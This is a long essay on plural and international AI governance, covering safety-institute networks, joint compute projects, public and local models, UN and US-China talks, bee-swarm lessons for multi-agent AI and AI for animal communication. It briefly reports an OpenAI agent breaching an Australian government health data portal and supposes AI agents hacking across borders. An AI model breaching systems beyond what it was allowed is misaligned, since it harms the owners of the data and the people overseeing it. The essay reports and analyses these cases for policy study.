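The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, connects the public bodies that test AI models in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare testing methods but have no joint power to delay a model's release.

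In one of the joint exercises, led by Singapore's institute, members used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found differences between languages that testing only in English would have missed. The models' safeguards were more robust in some languages than in others, and the reliability of a model acting as judge, compared with human reviewers, also varied.

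Members share methods more readily than access to unreleased models, and a Kenyan or Korean institute can't test a model that its developer has shown only to the US government. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. An American executive order of June 2026 also invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' early access. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this scheme will connect with the center's evaluations.

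China is not a member of the network. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Two networks could check each other's results if both could test the same models, but they will be much less useful if each can test only the models from its own side.

### Computing power and money

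Proposals for a joint AI laboratory usually copy one of three older organisations:

| Organisation | Start | Who paid and decided | What members got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (particle physics) | 1954, with 12 European states | Richer states pay more, but each has one vote | Shared machines and published results |
| Intelsat (satellite communications) | 1964, led by the United States | Votes in proportion to investment | Use of a satellite network |
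| Airbus (aircraft) | 1970, with France and West Germany | National aerospace companies, with government loans | Sales, jobs and a rival to American manufacturers |

A "CERN for AI" would have to keep secrets from the public, and perhaps from some of its own members, because a frontier model has great military and commercial value. CERN's members can publish their results because a new particle has little immediate value of either kind.

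Intelsat is a better guide to what a leading power might accept. The United States began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the US could block them but couldn't make them alone. A later agreement capped each member's share at 40%. Forethought's series on an international AGI project uses Intelsat as a model for this reason.

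Airbus shows that several governments can build a commercial rival to established companies, but it took about three decades to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year, which it first did in 2003. An AI consortium that took that long to catch up would be useless for most of that time.

Pooling also has limits. If every country except the United States and China combined its large AI supercomputers, the group would have the remaining 10% of the computing power, less than a seventh of the American total. American companies divide that total among themselves, but even five equal shares would be 15% each. Such a group could train useful models, but it would struggle to match the leaders without building many more data centres.

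The arrangements governments have made are more modest. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. The State Department expects to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by tracking them through Panama's ports and customs. Participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Pax Silica pools supply chains but doesn't give members a share in a common computer or model.

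A proposed UN fund for AI is at an earlier stage. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said in July that it was too early to discuss figures.

### Models

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most complete examples of a public model. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for assembling the data, so outsiders can examine how the model was built as well as what it does.

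Other countries can download and adapt Apertus without permission, but its Swiss developers decide what goes into each version, so countries share the model's use more than its development. OpenEuroLLM is closer to joint development. About 20 European universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for the EU's languages, with a budget of around €37 million. That is enough to train useful models but far less than frontier developers spend.

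Public models could also make different mistakes from commercial ones, since their developers choose training data by different criteria. Apertus, for example, excludes material from websites whose owners have opted out of AI training. But it is a transformer that learned largely from the public web, so it probably shares many errors with other models. A country that wanted to use it to check a commercial model would have to measure how often both are wrong on the same questions.

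Companies have shared more capable models than governments have. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China's open model releases had done more to build other countries' abilities than its diplomatic commitments had. A country that builds on such a release gets a strong model cheaply, but has no guarantee that the company will release the next one.

### Decisions

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people took part, from nearly 170 states as well as companies, universities and civil society groups. They discussed the opportunities AI offers, unequal access to it, safety and human oversight. The dialogue cannot make binding rules. Its second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate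 covers nothing after that.

According to EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments. This would suit many governments. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank strengthening countries' capacities first, while most other groups put safety first.

The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not specify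 which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably to assign technical staff. The channel would likely be used if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other.

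The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

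VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. The requirement could also mean very little, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Trump said after the trip that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins".

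### The argument from knowledge

Supporters of pooling give three main arguments. The first is that AI works and fails differently in different places, local people are well placed to notice how, and developers and governments elsewhere will make better decisions if they hear about it.

The first two premises have good support. The joint tests found that safeguards vary by language. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes that developers train models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and that mistranslations can affect diagnoses and treatment. A clinic in the affected region may notice such an error long before the developer does.

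The third premise is weaker, because a company or government can read a shared report and change nothing. Supporters can reply that the reports have already influenced laws. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, and that the report's categories of risk appear in Chinese law. The remarks are anonymous, and a law can borrow a report's categories without making anyone more careful. Still, incident reports that use the same categories are easier to compare across borders, and any channel between governments would need comparable reports.

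### The argument from exposure

The next argument is about fairness. AI systems can harm people in countries that have no control over them. People exposed to serious risks should share in decisions about those risks, and governments can represent them. In one recent case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australians had no say in how the American company tested or contained its agents. The UN makes a similar case for its dialogue, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) repeats the UN's claim that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules.

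Decisions can be slow when many states must agree. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Baerbock describes agreement among 193 states as "almost impossible". For example, if each state independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all 193 would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. A group of 24 states would agree 29% of the time, and a group of two 90% of the time. States often follow their allies, so the real odds are better, but they still fall as the group grows. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions without unanimous support, but these generally do not bind the states that dissent.

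Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports Baerbock's reply that groups of countries can act without waiting for all 193 UN member states, as they have on climate change and human rights. This answers the objection about speed but somewhat weakens the argument from exposure, since the countries outside the group may be the ones at risk. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026, has no Western members and few African ones, and Pax Silica does not include China.

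States also disagree about values. In their statements to the UN dialogue, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Omitting a subject from a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, but these governments clearly had different priorities.

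Nations may not need shared values to agree on particular harms. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the US-China channel might cover accidents such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which neither government wants. The two could keep cooperating on such cases while disagreeing about free speech or surveillance. Economic growth is even easier to agree on. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), innovation ministers from the G20 countries, including China, issued a joint statement in September supporting innovation and worker training.

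Governments may also be unable to represent the people exposed to a risk, given how differently governments and other groups ranked safety in the UN consultations. Citizens' assemblies and public surveys are possible remedies. Exposure to a risk may also entitle a country to something less than a vote, such as prompt warning, information about what happened, or compensation.

### The argument from racing

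A third argument for joint projects is that they reduce the racing that discourages caution, because partners who share the results have less reason to fear being overtaken. If enough of the likely racers join, all of them can be careful without falling behind.

Whether pooling resources reduces competition between nations depends on which ones join. A project that included most of Europe but neither the United States nor China would add a competitor to the race. One led by the United States might reduce rivalry among its members but intensify it with China. The US-China dialogue includes the right countries but leaves them as competitors. It could still reduce the racing that occurs when each side overestimates the other's progress or suspects that the other has stopped testing its models.

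A joint project may also concentrate power, because no one outside it could match whoever controls it. Voting rules like Intelsat's partly address this, since they can stop the largest member from acting alone. But the rules only work to the extent that members can enforce them. If all the computers are in one country, its government could ignore the rules and seize the computers and the model. The partners could spread the computers over several countries so that no single site could train or run the model, but this would make training slower and more expensive, and each site would be another target for thieves.

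### One project for the world or one for each nation

The most ambitious proposal for a joint project is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits fairly, and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Companies could still build AI systems for specific tasks. The proposal does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

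If it worked, MAGIC would stop developers from racing each other and remove the danger that one of them releases a harmful model on its own judgement. But it would bring nations together by replacing many independent developers with one. Its researchers would have no rival laboratory to expose their mistakes, and every country would depend on the same few models, whose errors governments could not remove by voting.

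MAGIC could preserve some variety by running several teams that use different data and designs and look for faults in one another's models. But the teams would share an employer, whose leaders could close any team that reported problems. Independent auditors with access to the models would help more, especially if member states appointed and paid them separately.

The proposal also depends on both leading countries taking part. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and both countries still treat its development as a contest. A serious disaster might change their positions, but MAGIC is not a realistic option at present.

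Sovereign AI is close to the opposite approach. A state builds or controls its own models or computing infrastructure so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. The fear of being cut off is reasonable. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica want assurances of continued access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Trump has also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

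Sovereign projects increase the number of AI developers but don't combine the countries' resources. If twenty countries equally divided the 10% of computing power outside the United States and China, each would have 0.5%, or 1/150 of the American total. All twenty would also pay separately for much of the same work, such as cleaning data and building safety tests.

Twenty models would not provide twenty independent opinions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about two independent models. A joint project that trained three models designed to be very different might correct more errors at a much lower cost.

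This objection is weak if the aim is security of supply. A country can benefit from a domestic model that makes the same mistakes as an American one, as long as nobody abroad can switch it off. But supplies can also fail together, since twenty national data centres that all use chips from the same American company depend on the same export licences. Many countries could get most of the protection they want by running an open-weight model on domestic hardware instead of training their own. They could then spend the savings on testing the model and adapting it to local needs.

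### Local models as a third way

Another proposal from Brookings starts with communities. In *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem*, Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025) argue that governments that want AI for the public good face two poor choices. The first is sovereign AI, which is expensive and has no clear path to independence or frontier performance. The second is a scattered set of "AI for good" applications, many of which seem to have been built without a clear problem to solve. Neither produces the detailed local data that shared problems require, and both leave power with a few companies.

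Their third way uses ideas from the science of collective intelligence. Thousands or even millions of communities would own small local language models, or "LocalMs", trained on data they control. A fishing village, for example, might train one on its catch records and its fishers' knowledge of the coast. Privacy-preserving methods would let communities combine their models without sharing the underlying data, and trusts or cooperatives would govern the combined models.

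Taylor and colleagues give three principles. People should treat AI as a social technology that depends on human contributions, and value those contributions fairly. AI agents should be loyal to the people or communities they serve, as a lawyer is to a client. Supporters should concentrate on a few ambitious applications that no single actor could build alone. One of their examples is an international platform for trading green energy, where local models would check carbon emissions data at the source.

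The proposal would pool unwritten knowledge and knowledge that its holders will not give to a foreign company, both of which the other plans largely neglect. A group of models should gain most when its members have different information, but in experiments small models often failed to share what they had. Taylor and colleagues do not report a test in which combined local models beat a single large one. Two of them disclose ties to groups whose work the essay recommends. Thomas Kehler co-founded Common Good AI, and Sandy Pentland leads Deliberation.io.

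A village's own records aren't enough to train a language model from scratch, so it would adapt one that a company or public laboratory had already trained. If a million communities adapted the same base model, their models would share many of the same errors. Choosing among several base models, including public ones such as Apertus, would reduce this problem.

Taylor and colleagues call local models inexpensive but give no figures. A rough calculation suggests that computing would be the smallest part of the bill. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of local text therefore takes about

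6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish adapting a model in under three and a half hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $7, so a million communities could each adapt a model for a total of about $7 million.

People would cost far more, because someone has to collect the records, get consent, check the model's answers and settle disputes about who may use it. If each community paid a part-time organiser $20,000 a year, the total would be $200 million a year for 10,000 communities and $20 billion for a million. Poor communities, which often have the knowledge that existing models lack, would be the least able to pay.

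The base models would cost extra. On the same assumptions, one training run for a model the size of the larger Apertus model would cost about $9 million in computing, before salaries, data preparation and failed attempts. Frontier models cost much more. Taylor and colleagues propose an "Airbus for AI" for the most demanding applications. National AI laboratories from middle powers would work with private companies and offer the results as public utilities.

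The third way therefore still needs governments to pool money and computing power. They would share the expensive base models and leave local data and uses to communities, which would avoid both a global monopoly and duplicate national projects. This approach would not slow the leading developers, and Taylor and colleagues present it as a complement to the developers' pursuit of AGI. A country that adopted it would still need another way to influence what those developers release.

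## Including other species

Proposals to include other species often combine three separate claims: that animal groups are good models for AI systems, that animals and ecosystems hold useful information, and that animals' interests should count in decisions about AI. Unlike countries, other species cannot protest when they are left out of such decisions.

A bee swarm choosing a home is a clear case of collective intelligence, but engineers who copy its method build a group made up only of machines. Using animals' information is collective intelligence when animals and people solve a problem together, though often people are simply studying the animals. Counting animals' interests is representation. It concerns whom a decision should serve, and it would matter even if people had nothing to learn from animals.

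### How a bee swarm chooses a home

When a strong honeybee colony divides, the queen and about half the workers leave and gather on a branch. Several hundred scouts then search for a hollow tree while thousands of other bees wait. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, describe how the scouts choose:

1. Each scout searches separately. One that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, in which the angle of its run gives the direction of the site and the duration gives the distance.
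2. Better sites get longer dances. A scout's first dance may have 100 or more circuits for an excellent site, but only about a dozen for a mediocre one.
3. Scouts that follow the dance inspect the site themselves, and dance for it only if they also judge it good.
4. A scout keeps revisiting its site, but each new dance is about 15 circuits shorter, until it stops dancing. Support for a site therefore fades unless new scouts keep confirming it.
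5. Once about 15 scouts are at one site together, they return to the swarm and make a piping signal that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm usually leaves an hour or more later.

The shrinking dances exaggerate differences in quality. If a scout's first dance has n circuits, where n is a multiple of 15, its dances add up to

n(n + 15) / 30

A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 315 in all, and one that starts with 30 performs 45. The better site therefore gets three times as much advertising at first and seven times as much in total.

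Experiments on an island with few trees showed that a swarm decides when a quorum of about 15 scouts gathers at a site, not when the dancers agree. When Seeley and colleagues put five identical nest boxes side by side, the scouts spread out among them and no box filled up quickly. Swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 when there was one box. With two excellent boxes in different places, swarms took off while scouts were still dancing for both. Agreement still matters for the flight, because a divided swarm cannot fly away and has to settle again.

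The method is accurate as well as quick. Bee swarms chose a roomy 40-litre box over four cramped 15-litre ones in four out of five trials, although scouts never found the best box first. The swarm compares sites even though hardly any single bee does. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most scouts that visit a site visit only one.

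Rival scouts also interfere with one another. A scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another, and a bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the whole process with an equation for xᵢ, the share of scouts committed to site i:

rate of change of xᵢ = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − xᵢ Σ βⱼᵢxⱼ

Here xᵤ is the share of uncommitted scouts. The four terms represent scouts discovering the site for themselves, abandoning it, joining after a dance, and leaving because of stop signals from supporters of other sites. The third term makes support grow faster for sites that are already popular, and the fourth helps the swarm break a tie between two equally good sites.

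### What carries over to machines

The most useful lesson for AI is that honeybee scouts inspect a site before they recommend it. When language models debate, they often confirm one another's wrong answers. A designer could let an agent endorse another's answer only after it has run the code or checked the source itself. Letting support fade over time, as the scouts' support does, would suit a shared record that can go out of date, because an entry would lose weight unless agents kept confirming it.

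A quorum lets designers trade speed for accuracy. Suppose 20 agents separately inspect a bad option, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. The group will almost certainly accept the option if one approval is enough, but the chance falls to about 5% if ten are required. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* explains that a quorum improves accuracy because several individuals must separately judge an option suitable. A quorum of copies of one language model provides much less protection, because the copies share most of their errors.

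*Temnothorax* ants use a similar method. According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, scouts wait longer before recruiting others to a poor site. They lead nestmates there slowly at first, then start carrying them once recruitment reaches a threshold. This suggests the principle is useful beyond bees, but ants and bees both have advantages that AI agents may lack. Colony members depend on the same nest, so a scout gains little by exaggerating, whereas an agent working for a company might benefit from promoting its owner's product. Evolution has also given scouts a shared standard for a good home, while people often disagree about what makes a good answer from an AI.

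Some software borrows little more than the vocabulary of swarms. *Directed Bee Colony Optimization Algorithm to Solve the Nurse Rostering Problem* describes agents that each find a possible roster and give it to a central system, which picks the best. A real swarm has no central system, though this may be a good way to write rosters.

### What people can learn from animals

Bees can also share their discoveries with people. *The neglected bee trees* describes how researchers read the dances of three swarms near the Hainich forest in Germany to learn how far into the forest a swarm might move. The bees' searching helped the researchers answer a question that people alone would have found difficult.

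Most AI projects treat animals mainly as subjects of study. Recordings of a forest can show which species live there and how healthy the forest is. But Allen (2026) reports in *AI listens in to help protect wildlife* that recorders can fill hundreds of gigabytes within weeks, more than experts can listen to. AI can sort the sounds much faster.

The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit organisation, has built one of the most versatile tools, a model called NatureLM-audio that answers written questions about recordings. Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, trained versions of it on a collection of 44 million pairs of sound and text, including some artificial recordings with precise labels. Accuracy rose on many tasks:

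| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Match a sound to a description from field notes | 28.7% | 97.9% |
| Tell whether a recording contains a bird | 54.7% | 91.5% |
| Identify behaviour | 33.7% | 87.1% |
| Choose which species called first | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| Recognise an unfamiliar species from examples | 27.0% | 65.0% |

These results come from several separately trained models, so no single model did everything in the table. The extra training did not help with counting the species in a recording, and general-purpose models were better at matching descriptions to crow calls. Plachouras and colleagues recommend that experts check the results, because an invented species or behaviour could mislead conservation decisions. A demonstration of the next version, Earth Species Project's *NatureLM-Audio 2*, picks out the calls in a clip of up to 30 seconds, names the species and labels the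 type of call.

AI can also reveal patterns people had missed. ynet's *ה-AI מתחיל לפענח את שפת החיות. ומה שהוא מגלה מפתיע* (2026) describes a study in Spain that used AI to sort more than 127,000 crow calls. Most were quiet sounds made at close range, not the loud calls researchers had thought most important. Another model, trained on 1.5 million zebra finch calls, can exchange calls with live birds, although this does not mean anyone understands the exchange.

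Project CETI, a nonprofit that studies sperm whales near Dominica, has the more ambitious aim of translating their communication. The whales use codas, which are short patterned sequences of clicks. According to Infobae's *El mar habla* (2026), researchers at MIT analysed almost 9,000 recordings and identified 156 distinct codas, which differ in rhythm, tempo, small timing adjustments and extra clicks. CETI's linguists later found features that resemble vowels.

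Nobody has established what the codas mean. A Gizmodo article reposted on SoylentNews reports that the team hopes to understand and use about 20 expressions by 2031, including some related to diving and sleep. Even the number of coda types is uncertain. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual catalogue as about 22 types, but the right number depends on which differences matter to whales, and researchers cannot determine that from recordings alone.

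People can use some of this information without translating it. Marine Technology News' *Project CETI Tracks Sperm Whale Conversations in Real Time* describes an underwater robot that steers towards sperm whales' clicks and might follow one whale for months. If its recordings showed that whales change their behaviour when ships pass, a government could slow or reroute the ships. For now, the robot can detect a whale's direction but not its exact position.

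### Whether AI distorts what it analyses

Bishop (2025), in *The Double Contingency Problem*, argues that AI tools for studying animal communication may hide the patterns researchers are looking for. Each species' communication developed under particular ecological and social conditions, and AI systems are shaped by the training data, design and goals that people chose for them. A system may therefore find patterns that suit its own way of processing sound and miss those that matter to the animals. For example, a model may analyse sound in windows of seconds or minutes, while a sequence of elephant calls may develop over days or weeks as a herd moves.

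In a 2026 study described in Infobae's *IA y lenguaje animal* (2026), Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues tested AI on sounds from toddlers who could not yet talk, because adults have some idea of what toddlers want. The toddlers made the sounds when they were distressed, calling a parent or asking for food. Two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech, grouped the sounds better than a traditional method did. But they still put some sounds with different messages together and separated others with the same message. Neither detected growing urgency over a series of sounds. The study shows that similar sounds can differ in meaning, but it did not test animals, so it does not show that AI will fail with whales.

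A model's training data and the wording of a question also affect its results. In The Indian Express' *Scientists are teaching AI to listen to India’s forests*, the researcher Kadambari Devarajan says that models trained mainly on recordings from the Global North do poorly in India. Earth Species Project's *What if a Model Knows More Than it Can Say?* (2026) reports that NatureLM-audio's performance depended on how people phrased their questions. Merging NatureLM-audio with the language model it was built from made it better at following varied instructions.

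Other evidence suggests that patterns learned from one group of animals can help with another. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new bioacoustic model shows the power of generalization* describes Perch 2.0, a model trained mostly on birds, with only about a dozen whale recordings. It scored 0.945 out of 1 at telling orca populations apart, while a model built for whales scored 0.821. But telling populations apart is much easier than knowing what their calls mean.

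Researchers studying African elephants came closer to identifying what calls mean. They used a fairly simple machine-learning method to look for calls that work like names, then played recordings to 17 elephants. The elephants responded more strongly to calls originally addressed to them. The algorithm had therefore helped people find a difference between calls that matters to elephants.

Bishop's warning is sound, but the further claim that different species' communication is "irreducibly different" is much harder to support. If that were strictly true, researchers couldn't tell whether a tool had distorted anything. Bishop proposes systems that monitor their own limitations and take part in animals' exchanges without disrupting them, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build or test them. Playing sounds to animals and watching how they react is a more practical check, because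 their reactions can show that the researchers were wrong.

### What people say they want

The Earth Species Project and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,057 people from 67 countries about using AI to understand animals. Participants also commented on one another's answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* gives the results:

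| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is this a good use of technology? | 45.2% yes, about 4% no |
| Should companies that profit from animals face strict rules on using it? | 84.9% yes |
| Should there be a ban on deceiving animals for commercial gain? | 68.3% yes |
| Who should own a recording of an animal? | 39.7% the community protecting the animals, 32.8% the person who recorded it, 17.3% the animals |
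| If AI revealed more about animals' needs, should they have a right to a representative, such as a lawyer? | 42.6% yes |
| What is the best way to protect animals? | 63.2% building relationships, 25.0% including all voices in shared decisions, 11.8% legal rights and representation |
| Is a society appealing if AI uses human and non-human data to guide its decisions? | 20.0% very, 59.2% somewhat |

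Participants worried more about people using the technology to exploit animals than about it failing. A hunter, for example, could lure animals with a convincing imitation of a mating call.

The survey shows clearer support for regulation than for representation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page reports that participants were highly open to legal representation, but fewer than half supported a right to a representative, and fewer than one in eight chose legal rights as the best approach. The sample averages only 16 people per country. In Pakistan, 94% agreed with a pessimistic comment about whether humans could tolerate other species, compared with 16% in Canada, but these figures may rest on very few people.

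Several questions also presupposed that AI could already reveal what animals need. People can agree with an appealing scenario without giving anything up, so a question that weighed whales' safety against higher shipping prices would be a harder test. The survey measures what people think, which may be very different from what would benefit animals.

### Councils and guardians

An Interspecies Council is a citizens' assembly in which people speak for animals, plants or ecosystems. Phoebe Tickell developed it in 2021 from the Council of All Beings, an earlier practice for dealing with ecological grief. According to the Repatterning Collective's *Learning Session 3*, organisers first identify the species or ecosystems a decision affects. Each participant studies one of them, including its behaviour, its needs and how these change with the seasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which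 everyone stays in role, and the organisers pass the results to the decision-makers.

Suppose a town plans to light a riverside path. The participant speaking for bats might say the lights would cut them off from their feeding grounds, while the one speaking for the trees might object to moving the path into the wood. Their council could make this conflict harder for the town to overlook, though it would not resolve it. Participants who prepare badly tend to offer general ideas about nature, which would be of little use to the town.

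The council makes no decisions. The Interspecies Council's *Bringing the voice of nature into decision-making* says that the UK government, local councils and communities have used the method. But there is little public evidence that it has changed a particular decision, and the Repatterning Collective calls this an open challenge. In 2026, DemocracyNext, which studies new forms of democracy, began a project with the University of Sydney to list such methods, assess their impact and run two experiments. One experiment could give some planners a council and others an ecologist's written report. If both groups made the same decisions, the role-play would have had little effect beyond that of the facts in the report.

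Legal guardians have more power. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. Two people speak for it, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the government. They have a legal duty to act in the river's interests, and a fund of NZ$30 million supports its health. But existing property rights remain, so the guardians can't stop every harmful use. The law also settled a claim that Māori had pursued for more than a century, so it protects their relationship with the river as well as the river itself.

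Guardianship can fail when nobody has worked out the details. In the same month, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and made state officials their guardians. The state government objected that the rivers flow through other states and that people might hold the guardians liable for floods. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

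### Whether anyone can speak for an animal

The argument for representing animals has three premises: animals have interests, someone can know what those interests are, and institutions can ensure that a proxy serves them.

The first premise is strong for animals that can suffer. A pig has an interest in avoiding pain whether or not it has anything like a language. The premise is less certain for insects. Rivers have no feelings, so a river's interests must mean something else, such as the conditions that support the life in it. The interests of individual animals and ecosystems can also conflict. Culling deer may help a forest recover, so a proxy for the deer and a proxy for the forest would probably disagree about a cull.

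People can often learn what animals want without translating their calls. Hens, for example, will push open heavily weighted doors to reach a nest before laying, which is good evidence that nests matter to them. Such tests work best for simple choices in controlled conditions. Nobody knows whether sperm whales would accept more noise in return for fewer collisions with ships.

The main objection is that people who claim to speak for animals really speak for themselves. Someone playing a river in a council may give the river their own opinion about housing. A language model asked to speak as a whale will mostly draw on what people have written about whales. Asking several models would not help much, because they share many errors.

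Supporters can reply that guardians of infants face the same problem, since an infant cannot instruct a guardian or say that the guardian has misunderstood. Guardians are still useful because they have a defined duty, can consult doctors and other experts, and answer to a court that can replace them. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed similar guardians for natural objects. He argued that it is easier to tell when a lawn needs water than what a government or company wants.

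The guardianship of infants is a good answer to the claim that representation without instructions is useless. But animals' guardians have less to guide them than infants' guardians, who were once infants themselves and may hear complaints from the child later. A proxy for animals therefore needs to rely more on evidence from their behaviour and health. AI can help provide that evidence, for instance by detecting that whales fall silent when ships approach. Such evidence is much more trustworthy than a chatbot playing a whale, because other researchers can check the recordings.

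The third premise depends on institutions, few of which are strong. A participant in an Interspecies Council has no lasting duty to the species they represent. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee is stronger, but it cannot block a policy. It reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare, and a minister must respond to Parliament within three months.

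### Animal-inclusive AI

Most AI policy still leaves animals out. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 calls for "human-centric" AI and does not mention animals. But Serbia's ethical guidelines for AI refer to animals' capacity for pain and fear, and in 2019 an EU expert group suggested that developers consider risks to animals. Mentioning animals in such documents is an easy first step, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out whether an AI system harms them.

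A proxy might do the most good in farming. Cameras and microphones can detect lameness or disease in thousands of animals, so farmers may treat them sooner. But a farm could also use AI to keep animals more profitably in worse conditions, or make the system less sensitive so that it reports fewer problems. Regulators could require farms to share the original data with independent inspectors. They should also check that the system measures signs of distress as well as growth and egg production, since a productive animal can still be suffering.

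Another proposal is to reduce language models' bias against some species. Researchers have found that some models condemn killing dogs for food but accept killing pigs, as do many of the people who wrote their training data. Training every model to condemn eating meat would be hard to justify, because it would impose one answer to a moral question on which people disagree. Developers could more easily defend testing whether models describe animals' capacities accurately, and whether they mention serious effects on animals when asked for advice on designing a farm or a road.

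AI that imitates animals needs its own rules. Scientists warn that realistic artificial calls could confuse or frighten animals and disrupt ecosystems, according to ynet. Governments could require a licence to play such calls to wild animals, except perhaps in small, closely supervised experiments. An independent panel of animal-behaviour experts could review each application and stop the work if the animals showed signs of distress.

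## Whether plural systems are more legitimate

People can speak for themselves about AI, but very few have any formal say in it. In November 2026, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. According to Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), he also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI. Having more companies would not resolve the problem Cooper raised, because they would be unelected too.

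Political theorists distinguish normative legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, from sociological legitimacy, people's belief in that right. A popular dictator has only sociological legitimacy, while an election commission that counted every vote correctly can have normative legitimacy even if half the country distrusts it.

Most of the available evidence is about what people believe. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent and that, in one survey, they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle it. Rose also cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while Audrey Tang helped introduce new ways to consult the public online. Taiwan also changed its government and handled the start of a pandemic well in those years, so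 the whole rise can't be attributed to consultation. Trust alone doesn't give anyone a right to decide, because a company can also gain it by advertising.

### Consent, procedure and results

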